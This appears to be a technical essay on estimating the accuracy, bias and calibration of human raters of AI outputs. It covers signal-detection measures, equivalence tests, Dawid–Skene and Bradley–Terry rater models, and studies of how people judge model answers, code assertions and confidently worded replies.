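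It is hard to tell whether a weak rater knows when they are guessing. At 60% accuracy, even an ideal rater has a type 2 area of only 0.58. After 200 judgements the margin of error is about 0.08 either way, which is enough to reach 0.5, the value for a rater whose confidence is unrelated to their accuracy.

### A rater who gets 104 of 200 right

Suppose a rater chooses between two answers in 200 pairs and picks the better one 104 times. The better answer comes first in 100 of the pairs. The rater picks the first answer in 53 of those and in 49 of the other 100. The rater's mean confidence is 84.3% when right and 83.7% when wrong.

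| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52% | 45% to 59% |
| d′ | 0.07 | −0.17 to 0.32 |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | 32 points | 25 to 39 points |
| Type 2 area | 0.51 | 0.43 to 0.59 |

A strong order bias can hide a rater's ability, as it did for rater D. A rater who picked the first answer in 99 of the pairs where it was better and 95 of the pairs where it was worse would also score 104, but have a d′ of 0.48.

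The rater in the table has negligible order bias but is clearly overconfident, since a rater with the accuracy this one claims would have judged about 168 pairs correctly. It is less certain that the rater is guessing. The score is not significantly different from chance (p is about 0.6), but it is also compatible with a true accuracy of 58%.

Failing to beat chance is weak evidence of guessing because short tests often miss small abilities. On a test of 200 pairs, a rater with a true accuracy of 55% would beat chance at the usual 5% significance level only about a quarter of the time. The same problem affects research on unconscious learning, where researchers often test whether participants are aware of a pattern they have learned and treat a nonsignificant score as a sign that they are not. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) describes a pooled analysis of 67 experiments with nonsignificant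 awareness scores. Taken together, the participants scored clearly above chance. The average test had about a 20% probability of detecting awareness.

### Showing that someone is guessing

An equivalence test assumes that a rater is not guessing until the data show otherwise. The developer first chooses a range around 50% accuracy within which any difference from chance is too small to matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the rater's accuracy is above the bottom of the range and below the top. At the 5% level, the rater counts as guessing if the 90% confidence interval for accuracy lies entirely inside the range.

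For the rater with 104 correct, that interval runs from 46% to 58%. It fits within 10 points of 50% but not within 5.

If a rater really is guessing, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of showing it is

n = 0.25 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / margin².

The 0.25 is the variance of a coin flip. The 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level, and the 1.282 leaves a 10% risk of failing at each end of the range. A margin of 5 percentage points requires about 860 pairs, and the rater would have to get between 411 and 449 of them right. If the rater's true accuracy is 52% rather than 50%, the number of pairs needed doubles to about 1,720.

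Whether 5 points is the right margin depends on how the project uses its labels. If three raters are each right 55% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right 57% of the time, which for most purposes is little better than guessing. It would take about 70 such raters for the majority to be right 80% of the time.

Most developers can ask an easier question. They need to know whether a rater is good enough for the job and whether the stated confidence is believable, and a guesser fails both tests quickly:

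| What the test has to show about someone who is in fact guessing | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| Accuracy is below the 84% they claim | About 15 |
| Accuracy is below 65% | About 65 |
| Accuracy is within 10 points of 50% | About 215 |
| Accuracy is within 5 points of 50% | About 860 |
| Accuracy is within 3 points of 50% | About 2,400 |

The rater with 104 correct answers has an accuracy clearly below 65%. If the work requires 65%, the developer can retrain or reassign the rater without first finding out whether they know a little or nothing.

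Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the score, can also provide positive evidence for guessing. Leganes-Fonteneau, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding pitfalls*, propose using them to identify people who lack knowledge, because a nonsignificant result is not evidence that knowledge is absent. The result depends heavily on the accuracy assumed for an able rater. If any accuracy from 50% to 100% is equally likely, a score of 104 favours guessing by about 7 to 1. If the range is 50% to 60%, the same score favours guessing by only 1.4 to 1. An analyst should therefore fix the range before seeing the scores.

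### Borrowing strength from other raters

Few raters will judge 860 test items, but a project may have scores from dozens of people. A hierarchical model treats each rater's d′ as a draw from a population whose mean and spread it estimates from everyone's data. Each rater's estimate is then a compromise between their own score and the group mean, and the weight on their own score is roughly

w = variance between raters / (variance between raters + sampling variance).

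Suppose the raters on a project have a mean d′ of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. For a rater with 104 of 200 correct, w is 0.91, and the estimate moves from 0.07 to 0.14. For a rater with 10 of 20 correct, w is 0.50, and the estimate moves from 0 to 0.40. The second estimate moves halfway to the mean because a score this low is more likely to occur by chance on 20 items than on 200.

It also gives the probability that the rater is close enough to guessing, meaning that their accuracy is within 5 points of 50% (a d′ between −0.18 and 0.18). Based on the 200 pairs alone, the probability is about 78%. Taking the other raters into account lowers it to 63%. Servajean and Servajean define similar "regions of practical equivalence" for language models, but for the opposite reason, because they had at least 10,000 trials per task, enough to make trivial differences statistically significant.

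*Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) shows how to fit a hierarchical model with free software. In its example, 48 people each judged 300 words as old or new. The standard deviation of d′ between people was 0.44 when d′ was calculated separately for each person and 0.42 in the hierarchical model, because some of the apparent variation was sampling error. The hierarchical model changed the estimates most for people with extreme scores.

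Assuming that raters' sensitivity follows a single bell-shaped distribution is risky when looking for guessers. If most raters are able and a few are guessing, the model will pull the guessers' estimated sensitivity towards that of the able majority. A model with a separate group of raters whose d′ is zero avoids this, provided each rater has judged enough items to show which group they belong to.

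### Patterns that look like overconfidence

People tend to be overconfident on hard items and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Fischhoff and Slovic's participants were slightly underconfident on the two tasks where they were right about 77% of the time. Fischhoff and Slovic cite Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1977 finding that calibration improves as accuracy rises from 50% to about 75%, and worsens above that.

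Part of the effect follows from the scale. Confidence in a choice between two answers starts at 50%, so a guesser's confidence can be too high but not too low. A rater who picks confidence ratings at random between 50% and 100% averages 75%. That makes them 25 points overconfident when guessing, 5 points overconfident when right 70% of the time, and 15 points underconfident when right 90% of the time, even though they use the scale the same way throughout. Comparing two raters' overconfidence is therefore fair only if they judged equally difficult items.

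The plots that made the Dunning–Kruger effect famous sort people into quarters by test score and compare each quarter's score with its self-assessment. The lowest quarter overrates itself and the highest underrates itself. But this pattern would appear even if everyone were equally able and perfectly calibrated. If every rater in a group were right 70% of the time and said 70%, luck alone would give the lowest quarter an average score of about 57% on a 20-item test and the highest about 83%, so the lowest quarter would seem 13 points overconfident.

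This is regression to the mean, and it affects any search for guessers that picks out low scorers. Shanks shows it in data from a learning experiment in which 14 of 40 people scored at or below chance on the first half of an awareness test. On the second half, those 14 improved by 8 percentage points on average, and were no longer at chance. The two halves correlated at only 0.37. If a test of raters were that unreliable and the average score were 70%, someone who scored 52% should be expected to score 63% on a second test, since 70 − 0.37 × 18 is about 63. (The correlation does the same job as w.)

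Shanks's remedy is to select people on one set of items and measure them on another, such as the odd and even items of a single test. In the imaginary group above, sorting people by the odd items and scoring them on the even ones would remove the false Dunning–Kruger pattern. Other researchers disputed the critique in 2021, and *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* is a reply to them. Whichever side is right, the precaution takes little extra work with raters.

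An average can also hide guessing. Consider a rater who is right 85% of the time in three subjects and 50% of the time in a fourth, and who always reports 80% confidence. If the test covers the subjects equally, overall accuracy is 76% and overconfidence is only 4 points, but in the fourth subject overconfidence is 30 points. Detecting this requires enough items in each subject. At 65 items for each combination of four subjects and two difficulty levels, the test would need 520 items, so it makes sense to start with the subjects where mistakes would do the most harm.

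Testing many raters at once can make some skilled raters look like guessers and some guessers look skilled or misled. If 100 raters each judge 50 pairs and all have a true accuracy of 60%, about three-quarters of them will not score significantly above chance, and the unluckiest will score around 43%. If all 100 are guessing, one or two will look skilled and one or two will look misled. Statistical corrections such as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of flags that are wrong, reduce the number of guessers flagged by mistake but miss more of the skilled raters. Retesting the flagged raters on new items helps with both problems.

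### Confidence that is informative at chance

In the standard model, a guesser's type 2 area must be 0.5. *Blind Insight* (Scott, Dienes and colleagues, 2014) reported an exception. It pooled eight experiments in which 450 students memorised strings of letters, were told that the strings followed complex rules, and then judged whether each of 60 or 64 new strings followed the same rules. After each judgement, the students rated their confidence from 50 to 100.

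The researchers selected students with a d′ of zero or less on the first 75% of the test. On the remaining 25%, the 33 students who qualified still performed at chance, with a d′ of −0.06 (95% interval −0.29 to 0.18). Yet their confidence was related to whether they were right (p = 0.028), about as strongly as among 165 students who had done better than chance. They were right 50% of the time when they expressed some confidence and 42% of the time when they said they were guessing. Scott and colleagues conclude that confidence must draw on information that the verdict does not use, or use the same information differently. In their simulations, unequal spreads and a drifting criterion were both unlikely to produce the result.

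The researchers selected students on one set of trials and tested them on another, as Shanks later recommended, so simple regression to the mean doesn't explain the finding. But the evidence is thin. Each of the 33 students contributed only about 15 judgements. The researchers had also first selected students on half the test, and switched to 75% of it after the selected students scored above chance on the other half (d′ of 0.20). This left fewer judgements for detecting any remaining ability.

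Raters of AI outputs can score at chance overall and still have informative confidence because the items mix subjects, much as mixing easy and hard items can inflate the M-ratio. Suppose a rater is sure about history questions and gets 70% right, but is unsure about chemistry questions and gets 30% right because plausible errors fool them. In an equal mix, their accuracy is 50% but their type 2 area is 0.70. This pattern is therefore a reason to check each subject separately before concluding that the rater is guessing.

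## Estimating raters' ability when the correct answers are unknown

Showing that a rater is guessing can take hundreds of gold labels, and nobody has them for much of the work raters do. A developer can instead plant flaws in some outputs, show raters the same item twice, look for contradictions among their choices, or compare raters with one another. Each of these methods measures only part of a rater's ability, and comparing raters can give badly wrong estimates when they share a mistake.

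### Planted errors

A developer who inserts a wrong figure into a sound summary knows the result is flawed, so nobody has to label it. The share of these altered outputs that a rater rejects is a hit rate, and the share of ordinary outputs the rater rejects can set an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. Suppose a rater rejects 60% of the altered outputs and 20% of the ordinary ones. Some ordinary outputs are also flawed, but as long as the rater rejects at least 20% of those, the false-alarm rate is at most 20%, and d′ for the planted kind of error is at least about 1.1. If 10% of the ordinary outputs are flawed and the rater rejects 60% of those, the false-alarm rate is 15.6% and d′ is 1.27.

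The hit rate applies only to the kinds of flaw the developer planted. A rater who is good at spotting invented citations but often misses reasoning errors will look excellent if every planted flaw is an invented citation. Planted flaws may also be easier to spot than the errors of a model trained with RLHF to please raters.

Sometimes the planted difference doesn't show up. Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, made pairs of customer-service transcripts by instructing an AI agent to do better in one than in the other on a criterion such as friendliness. The majority of three annotators preferred the transcript meant to be better in only 73.3% of 150 pairs. Two AI judges then removed the pairs where they did not see the intended difference, which raised the figure to 84.6% for the remaining 104. This filtering could leave only obvious cases, although the annotators' average confidence hardly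 changed here.

Developers collecting preference labels can mix in "golden questions", whose answers they already know. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models a rater who judges carefully with probability θ and otherwise chooses at random. On a pair where every careful reader would choose the same answer, this rater is right with probability (1 + θ)/2, so a score of 80% implies a θ of 0.6. On a harder pair, where careful readers choose the better answer only 60% of the time, the same rater would choose it 56% of the time. Easy golden questions therefore measure attention, and an attentive rater can still be persuaded by a wrong answer.

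### Repeated items and circular choices

A rater who contradicts themselves must be wrong at least once. Suppose a rater is right with probability *a* each time they judge an item, and the two judgements are independent. They will agree with themselves on *a*² + (1 − *a*)² of the repeated items. A rater who agrees with themselves on a share *s* of items can therefore be right at most

(1 + √(2*s* − 1)) / 2

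of the time. The limit holds even if some items are harder than others. For a rater with 82% self-agreement it is 90%, but someone who is wrong 90% of the time also agrees with themselves on 82% of items. Perfect self-agreement is compatible with any accuracy at all.

Memory makes raters look more consistent than they are, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items between the two showings of a repeated item. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, which is enough to identify a rater who answers at random but not to measure accuracy. If a rater gives matching verdicts on 16 of 20 items, the 95% interval for their self-agreement runs from about 58% to 92%, so the upper limit on their accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 96%.

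Circular preferences reveal noise in a rater's choices even when no pair is repeated. If a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking of the three fits all the choices. Two of the eight possible combinations of choices among three outputs are circular, so a rater who guesses produces a circle 25% of the time. A rater who picks the better output with probability *a* in every pair produces a circle with probability *a*(1 − *a*), which is 16% at 80% accuracy and 9% at 90%. Comparing ten outputs in all 45 pairs gives 120 sets of three to check, though the sets overlap and so are not independent evidence.

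As with repeated items, a rater can be consistent without being accurate. For example, a rater who always prefers the longer output never produces a circle. A circle is also not always a mistake, since a rater may care about accuracy in one pair and tone in the next. The test also has to be applied to one rater at a time, because combining consistent raters can produce a circle. If three people rank the outputs A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each is consistent, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

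### The Dawid–Skene model

In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed a way to estimate raters' error rates and the correct labels together, using only the raters' verdicts. For accept-or-reject judgements, the unknowns are the share of outputs that are flawed (*p*) and each rater's hit rate and false-alarm rate. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) calls this the two-coin model. The one-coin version gives each rater a single accuracy, so it cannot represent a rater who leans towards accepting or rejecting.

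The estimation goes as follows:

1. Take the majority verdict on each output as a provisional label.
2. Use these labels to calculate *p* and every rater's hit and false-alarm rates.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each output is flawed, given who rejected it.
4. Recalculate the rates, counting an output with a 70% chance of being flawed as 0.7 of a flawed output and 0.3 of a sound one.
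5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three raters, E, F and G, each judge the same 1,000 outputs, half of which are flawed. E rejects 90% of the flawed outputs and 10% of the sound ones, F 80% and 30%, and G 60% and 20%. The analyst knows none of this and sees only the first two columns below:

| Who rejects the output | Outputs | Majority label | Probability of a flaw, first pass | Probability of a flaw, final |
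|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, F and G | 219 | Flawed | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| E and F | 156 | Flawed | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| E and G | 61 | Flawed | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| F and G | 51 | Flawed | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| E only | 64 | Sound | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| F only | 124 | Sound | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| G only | 69 | Sound | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Nobody | 256 | Sound | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The probability that an output is flawed and only E rejects it is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.036. The probability that it is sound and only E rejects it is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.028. When only E rejects an output, the final probability that it is flawed is therefore 0.036/(0.036 + 0.028), or 0.56. This is above one half because E is reliable enough to outweigh F and G together.

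| Rater | Hit and false-alarm rates, scored against the majority | d′ | Final rates | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.90, 0.12 | 2.41 | 0.90, 0.10 | 2.56 |
| F | 0.87, 0.24 | 1.85 | 0.80, 0.30 | 1.37 |
| G | 0.68, 0.13 | 1.57 | 0.60, 0.20 | 1.10 |

The final rates are the true ones. Scoring against the majority makes F and G look better than they are because each rater's own vote helps decide the majority. The labels improve less than the rates do, from 88.9% correct under majority voting to 90.0%. The gain in label accuracy can be larger when raters vary more. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of them adversarial. All twelve missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. With three labels per item, the model recovered 88.1% of the true labels, compared with 79.4% for majority voting.

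### Why three raters can be enough

E and F both reject 37.5% of the outputs. Their separate rejection rates are 50% and 55%, so they would both reject only 27.5% if their verdicts were unrelated. If their errors are independent, the extra 10 percentage points can only come from both of them responding to the truth, and they equal

*p*(1 − *p*) × (E's hit rate − E's false-alarm rate) × (F's hit rate − F's false-alarm rate).

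The excess is 8 points for E and G and 5 points for F and G. Multiplying the two excesses that involve E and dividing by the third gives 0.10 × 0.08 / 0.05 = 0.16, which equals *p*(1 − *p*) times the square of the difference between E's hit rate and false-alarm rate. If *p* is 0.5, that difference is 0.8, which matches E's true rates. *p* itself can be estimated from how often all three raters reject the same output. Two raters give only one excess, which is not enough to work out each rater's difference. The same problem arises with three raters if G is guessing, because G's excess with E and with F is then zero and only the excess for E and F is left to work with.

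A second solution, with "flawed" and "sound" swapped, always fits the verdicts equally well. In that solution, E catches 10% of flaws and rejects 90% of sound outputs. To rule it out, the analyst has to assume that most raters do better than chance.

The other, stronger assumption, described in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), is that raters' errors are independent given the true label and that a rater's verdict depends on an item only through that label. Under this assumption, a rater is as likely to catch a fluent wrong answer as a clumsy one.

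### When the same text fools most raters

In the earlier example, two raters agree perfectly on 100 answers because both reject the 20 clumsy wrong ones and accept the 20 fluent wrong ones. If a third rater rejects all 40 wrong answers, the Dawid–Skene method estimates that only 20 answers are wrong, that the first two raters are perfect, and that the third has a false-alarm rate of 25%. In fact, the third rater is perfect and the other two miss half the wrong answers.

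This solution reproduces the frequency of every combination of verdicts exactly, so a test of the model's fit will not reveal a problem. Collecting more answers of the same kind will not help, and adding raters who are misled by the same fluent answers will make the dissenter look worse. Even when errors are independent, a rater's apparent ability depends on who else judged the same items. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) notes that a very reliable annotator who shares items with five others will seem dubious if three of them are unreliable.

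Real raters' errors can be correlated enough to distort these estimates. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the correlation between raters was 0.63. An analyst who saw only that figure, and assumed independent errors and equally able raters, would take its square root and estimate the raters' correlation with the truth at 0.79. The actual correlation was 0.49. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes the same problem with language models that judge whether claims are true. It used the Dawid–Skene model to estimate a ceiling on how often two models would agree on a false answer, but this ceiling can fall below the rate measured with real labels, because the method can treat agreement on a false claim as evidence that the claim is true.

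A few gold labels can fix much of this problem if the developer uses them on answers the raters disagree about. Checking five of the 20 answers that only the third rater rejected would show who was right on those five, and the analyst can then hold the known labels fixed while estimating the rest. Errors that fool every rater produce no disagreement, so finding them requires planting errors that are persuasive in the same way, or getting gold labels for a random sample of the outputs that every rater accepted.

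### Preference labels

Raters who choose between outputs need a different model, because what is unknown is how good each output is. Crowd-BT, published in 2013, adds a reliability parameter for each rater to the Bradley–Terry model. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, propose a successor called BBQ, in which a rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with probability *q* and otherwise flips a coin:

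P(rater prefers A to B) = *q* × P(A beats B) + (1 − *q*)/2.

BBQ alternates between two steps, as Dawid–Skene estimation does. Suppose it currently estimates that a rater's *q* is 0.6 and that A beats B 90% of the time. If the rater picks A, the probability that the choice was informed is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.20), or 73%. If the rater picks B, it is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.20), or 23%. The rater's new *q* is roughly the average of these probabilities over all their comparisons. BBQ then weights each choice by its probability of being informed when it updates the outputs' scores, so a rater who correctly goes against the consensus loses influence here too.

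Aczel and colleagues tested BBQ by resampling raters and checking how often it put the right item first. With unscreened raters judging compressed images, it did so 61% of the time, compared with 24% for a Bradley–Terry model that ignores rater quality and 32% for Crowd-BT. On over 100,000 comparisons of chat models, BBQ scored 98.5% and the Bradley–Terry model 97.4%. Raters' estimated quality correlated with their agreement with the final ranking (0.72 among the unscreened raters), but this cannot validate the estimates, because BBQ computes quality from that kind of agreement. BBQ also cannot represent a rater who is worse than chance, and its inventors note that it ignores order effects, so a sensitive rater with a strong order bias, like rater D earlier, will look much like someone who often guesses.

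*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied the Dawid–Skene model to preference labels. The model assumes that each comparison has one true label (first better, tie or second better) and that each rater has a fixed probability of giving each label for each possible true label. A rater's reliability is their average probability of giving the correct label, so guessing scores 0.33. The 227 raters in the MultiPref dataset had an average reliability of 0.646. A few scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate.

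The researchers then trained models on the inferred labels, giving more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agreed. With direct preference optimization on MultiPref, this method raised a Llama model's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6%. Instead dropping the comparisons where raters reported the least confidence raised it to 45.2%. The weighted method slightly lowered a Qwen model's win rate, from 78.2% to 77.1%.

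Better training results do not show that the reliability scores are right. The model has no term for difficulty, although Huang and colleagues write that the scores allow for it and so do not penalise raters with many ambiguous comparisons. Such raters will tend to disagree with others more and look less reliable. A second dataset, HelpSteer2, had no rater identities, so the researchers treated each position in the list of annotations as a person. The resulting scores, from 0.48 to 0.70, are weak evidence of any individual's ability.

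### Does filtering remove noise or minority views?

All these models assume that there is a true label to recover. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings in RLHF data do not reflect a preference at all, and they place responses on a spectrum. Non-attitudes, at one end, are answers people give only because the form requires one. Constructed preferences come next. People form these on the spot from whatever seems salient, so their answers carry some information but change with the wording. Genuine preferences, at the other end, stay stable over time and across wordings. A separate category, measurement artifacts, covers mistakes such as misreading the scale.

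They propose checking whether a rater gives similar answers when the same item returns later, when the wording or order changes, and across items that involve the same value. In PRISM, a dataset in which people score AI replies out of 100, they found 44 cases where someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same polite reply to "Hello". They classed 57% of the cases as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. Since they looked only at inconsistent ratings, these percentages do not measure how common non-attitudes are.

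Removing inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of the harm verdicts in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. One objection is that this filter removes people with unusual opinions as well as people who have no opinion.

The data give this objection some support. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, so the filter mostly removed permissive raters. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, which is evidence against the idea that the filter excludes a particular demographic group. The filter could still exclude people who share a minority opinion but belong to different demographic groups.

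The measure of inconsistency is also doubtful. For each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, it divides the variance of a rater's scores by the variance of random sets of the same rater's scores, instead of using repeated items. A rater who gives every self-harm prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 10 has a ratio of zero, which counts as perfectly consistent. A rater who reads closely and, within both themes, gives dangerous requests 90 and innocent ones 10 has a ratio of about 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

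Some verdicts would also change no matter which raters were removed. In simulations with panels of five, using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, while using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many of these changes are due to inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

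A filter based on true repeats would be fairer to raters with minority views. If seven of ten raters always find a kind of joke harmful and three never do, all ten pass a repeat test, whereas a Dawid–Skene analysis would treat the three as incompetent. Even a repeat test can be unfair to raters whose views are near the cutoff if it uses yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose each rater's scores vary randomly around a settled view with a standard deviation of 10 points, and anything above 50 counts as harmful. A rater whose settled view is 52 will give the same verdict twice only 51% of the time, while one whose view is 20 will almost always do so. If the test instead allows the two scores to differ by up to 15 points, both pass about 71% of the time.

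Kraus and Kroll also reject the opposite policy of keeping every response, since raters make careless mistakes even on subjective tasks. They suggest a pilot study to see whether clearer instructions resolve a disagreement. If it persists, it may reflect real differences between people, which a developer should record.

### Agreement among raters who feel certain

Raters' own confidence might also help identify reliable labels. In the *PADMÉ* study, annotators marked each choice as a guess, a leaning or certain. Chang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of raters. Alpha was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three annotators were certain and 0.270 on the other 109. If annotators chose each side about equally often, two of them would agree, on average, on roughly 77% of the first group and 64% of the second.

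Annotators therefore agreed more often when they were certain, but they could still be certain and wrong. Across the six pairings of annotators, two people who were both certain chose the same transcript in 137 of 176 cases. If one transcript in every pair is better, one of the two annotators was wrong in each of the other 39 cases, so at least 11% of these certain verdicts were wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because this count misses every case where both annotators were certain and chose the same wrong transcript.

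## How well people judge a model's answer on their own

Many people who judge an AI's output see only that output, with no opposing argument and no second system to point out mistakes. Experiments under these conditions seldom report d′, but several publish enough data to calculate it.

### Judging an answer by its explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can tell from a model's writing whether its answer is right. Participants saw a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions in subjects such as high-school physics, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers also recorded the probability each model assigned to its answer, but did not show it to participants. They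 chose questions that covered the whole range of these probabilities, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. The areas under the ROC curve can be converted to d′ by multiplying z(area) by √2, if the two curves have equal spread:

| Model | Area, people's estimates | d′ | Area, model's own probabilities | d′ |
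|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.589 | 0.32 | 0.751 | 0.96 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.602 | 0.37 | 0.746 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 0.592 | 0.33 | 0.781 | 1.10 |

The area under the ROC curve here measures sensitivity to wrong answers, because people rated the answer and not their own verdict on it. With a d′ of 0.32 and no response bias, someone who had to accept or reject each answer would be right about 56% of the time if half the answers were wrong. People also leaned towards believing the models, often giving high probabilities to wrong multiple-choice answers.

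The areas under the curve for people may be slightly too low, because the paper's formula gives no credit when a right and a wrong answer receive the same rating. If the analysis followed the formula literally, people lost credit whenever they gave a right and a wrong answer the same round number. A model's probabilities are finely graded, so they rarely tie.

A more important limit is that the participants knew little about the topics. After rating each multiple-choice answer, they chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Because they knew so little, they had to judge mostly by the prose. The models are also old, and newer ones make different and often subtler mistakes, so 0.59 is not an estimate of how well people judge current models.

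Seeing a model's arguments may not help people much more than seeing its answer alone. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people's accuracy on a set of questions rose from 56% to 69% after they consulted a model, and seeing its arguments did not significantly change the gain.

### Length and confident wording

Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third kind gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People thought answers with short explanations were more likely to be correct than answers with none, and answers with long explanations more likely still. But the longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve was 0.54 for long explanations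 and 0.57 for the sentence without reasons, and the data favoured no real difference between the two.

People also trusted an answer less when it began "I am not sure". This wording was unrelated to how likely the model was to be right, because each question appeared with all three levels of certainty. Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system whose wording matches the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as ratings of "I am not sure" answers to which the model had assigned a low probability. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, than estimates based on ordinary explanations.

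This works because readers can use the model's wording to judge its answers. Suppose 50 answers include "I am sure" and 40 of them are right, while another 50 include "I am not sure" and 15 of them are right. A reader who knows nothing about the subject but rates every "sure" answer higher will have an area of 0.75. Because this reader relies entirely on the model's wording, they can't catch errors in the "sure" answers. Matching the wording also did not make participants' own answers more accurate, since knowing that an answer is doubtful does not supply a better one.

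Earlier work had already found that tone affects judgements of fact. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make models write either cautiously or authoritatively, and asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the results. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers labelled a subset of 300 outputs themselves. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the shortfall was larger for assertive outputs and smaller for cautious ones. They even reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. (Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.)

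This is evidence of a bias related to tone, but it does not give a d′, because comparing overall error rates does not show whether the crowdworkers marked the right outputs. The gold labels may also be biased, since the people who made them were testing a hypothesis about the result. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are not strictly unbiased.

Crowdworkers also had trouble judging one fault at a time. When an answer came from a different prompt, they rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression early and then find errors to match it. A separate group's quality scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive an output seemed, though better answers may simply sound more assertive.

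Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested whether people act on confident language. They showed bilingual participants difficult geography questions with only the start of a model's reply, such as "I think it's…". Participants chose whether to rely on the model or look the answer up. On average, they relied on strongly worded replies about 65% of the time, ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese. They relied even more on plain replies with no expression of certainty.

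The same people were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues had expected this because Japanese speakers hedge more often, so a hedge carries less information. A warning phrase that makes English readers check an answer may not have that effect in another language.

Participants never saw an answer they could judge, so the study measures only response bias. Whether 65% is too much reliance depends on how bad an error is compared with having to look the answer up. On a separate set of multiple-choice questions, about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. At that rate, relying on the model is better unless an error is more than about 6.6 times as bad as a look-up. For the smallest model Rathi and colleagues tested, nearly half of such answers were wrong, so looking the answer up is better once an error is more than about twice as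 bad as a look-up.

### Programmers checking short pieces of code

Someone checking code can trace what it does, so they don't have to rely on tone alone. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to check assertions that language models had written. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition does not hold. Each assertion in the study described what a short function should return, and the programmers had to decide whether the description was right.

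The programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and rejected 49.0% of the incorrect ones. This is better than chance, because someone who guessed and accepted 73.9% of all assertions would have rejected only 26.1% of the incorrect ones. With a hit rate of 0.490 and a false-alarm rate of 0.261, d′ is 0.62 and c is +0.33, which indicates a moderate lean towards accepting.

Kaufman and colleagues emphasise that the odds of a right judgement were nearly three times as high for correct assertions as for incorrect ones. That ratio reflects raters' bias towards judging assertions correct, which is a smaller problem than their low sensitivity (d′). Overall accuracy was about 61%, and removing the bias without changing d′ would raise it only to 62%.

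One explanation they offer is that people tend to accept whatever an AI suggests. Their results for individual functions don't fit a uniform tendency of this kind:

| Function | Rejected the incorrect assertion | Rejected the correct assertion | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| common | 10% | 8% | 0.14 | +1.35 |
| has_close_elements | 18% | 23% | −0.20 | +0.83 |
| match_parens | 82% | 82% | 0.02 | −0.92 |
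| choose_num | 60% | 39% | 0.54 | +0.01 |
| any_int | 75% | 18% | 1.61 | +0.13 |

People nearly always accepted the assertions about the function "common" and nearly always rejected those about "match_parens". Kaufman and colleagues picked the first three functions because accuracy on their two assertions differed most, and the other two because it differed least, so the table exaggerates how much functions vary. Each percentage also comes from only about 14 judgements on average. Still, the overall c of +0.33 evidently averages over strong tendencies to accept and to reject, which seem to depend on how plausible each assertion looks.

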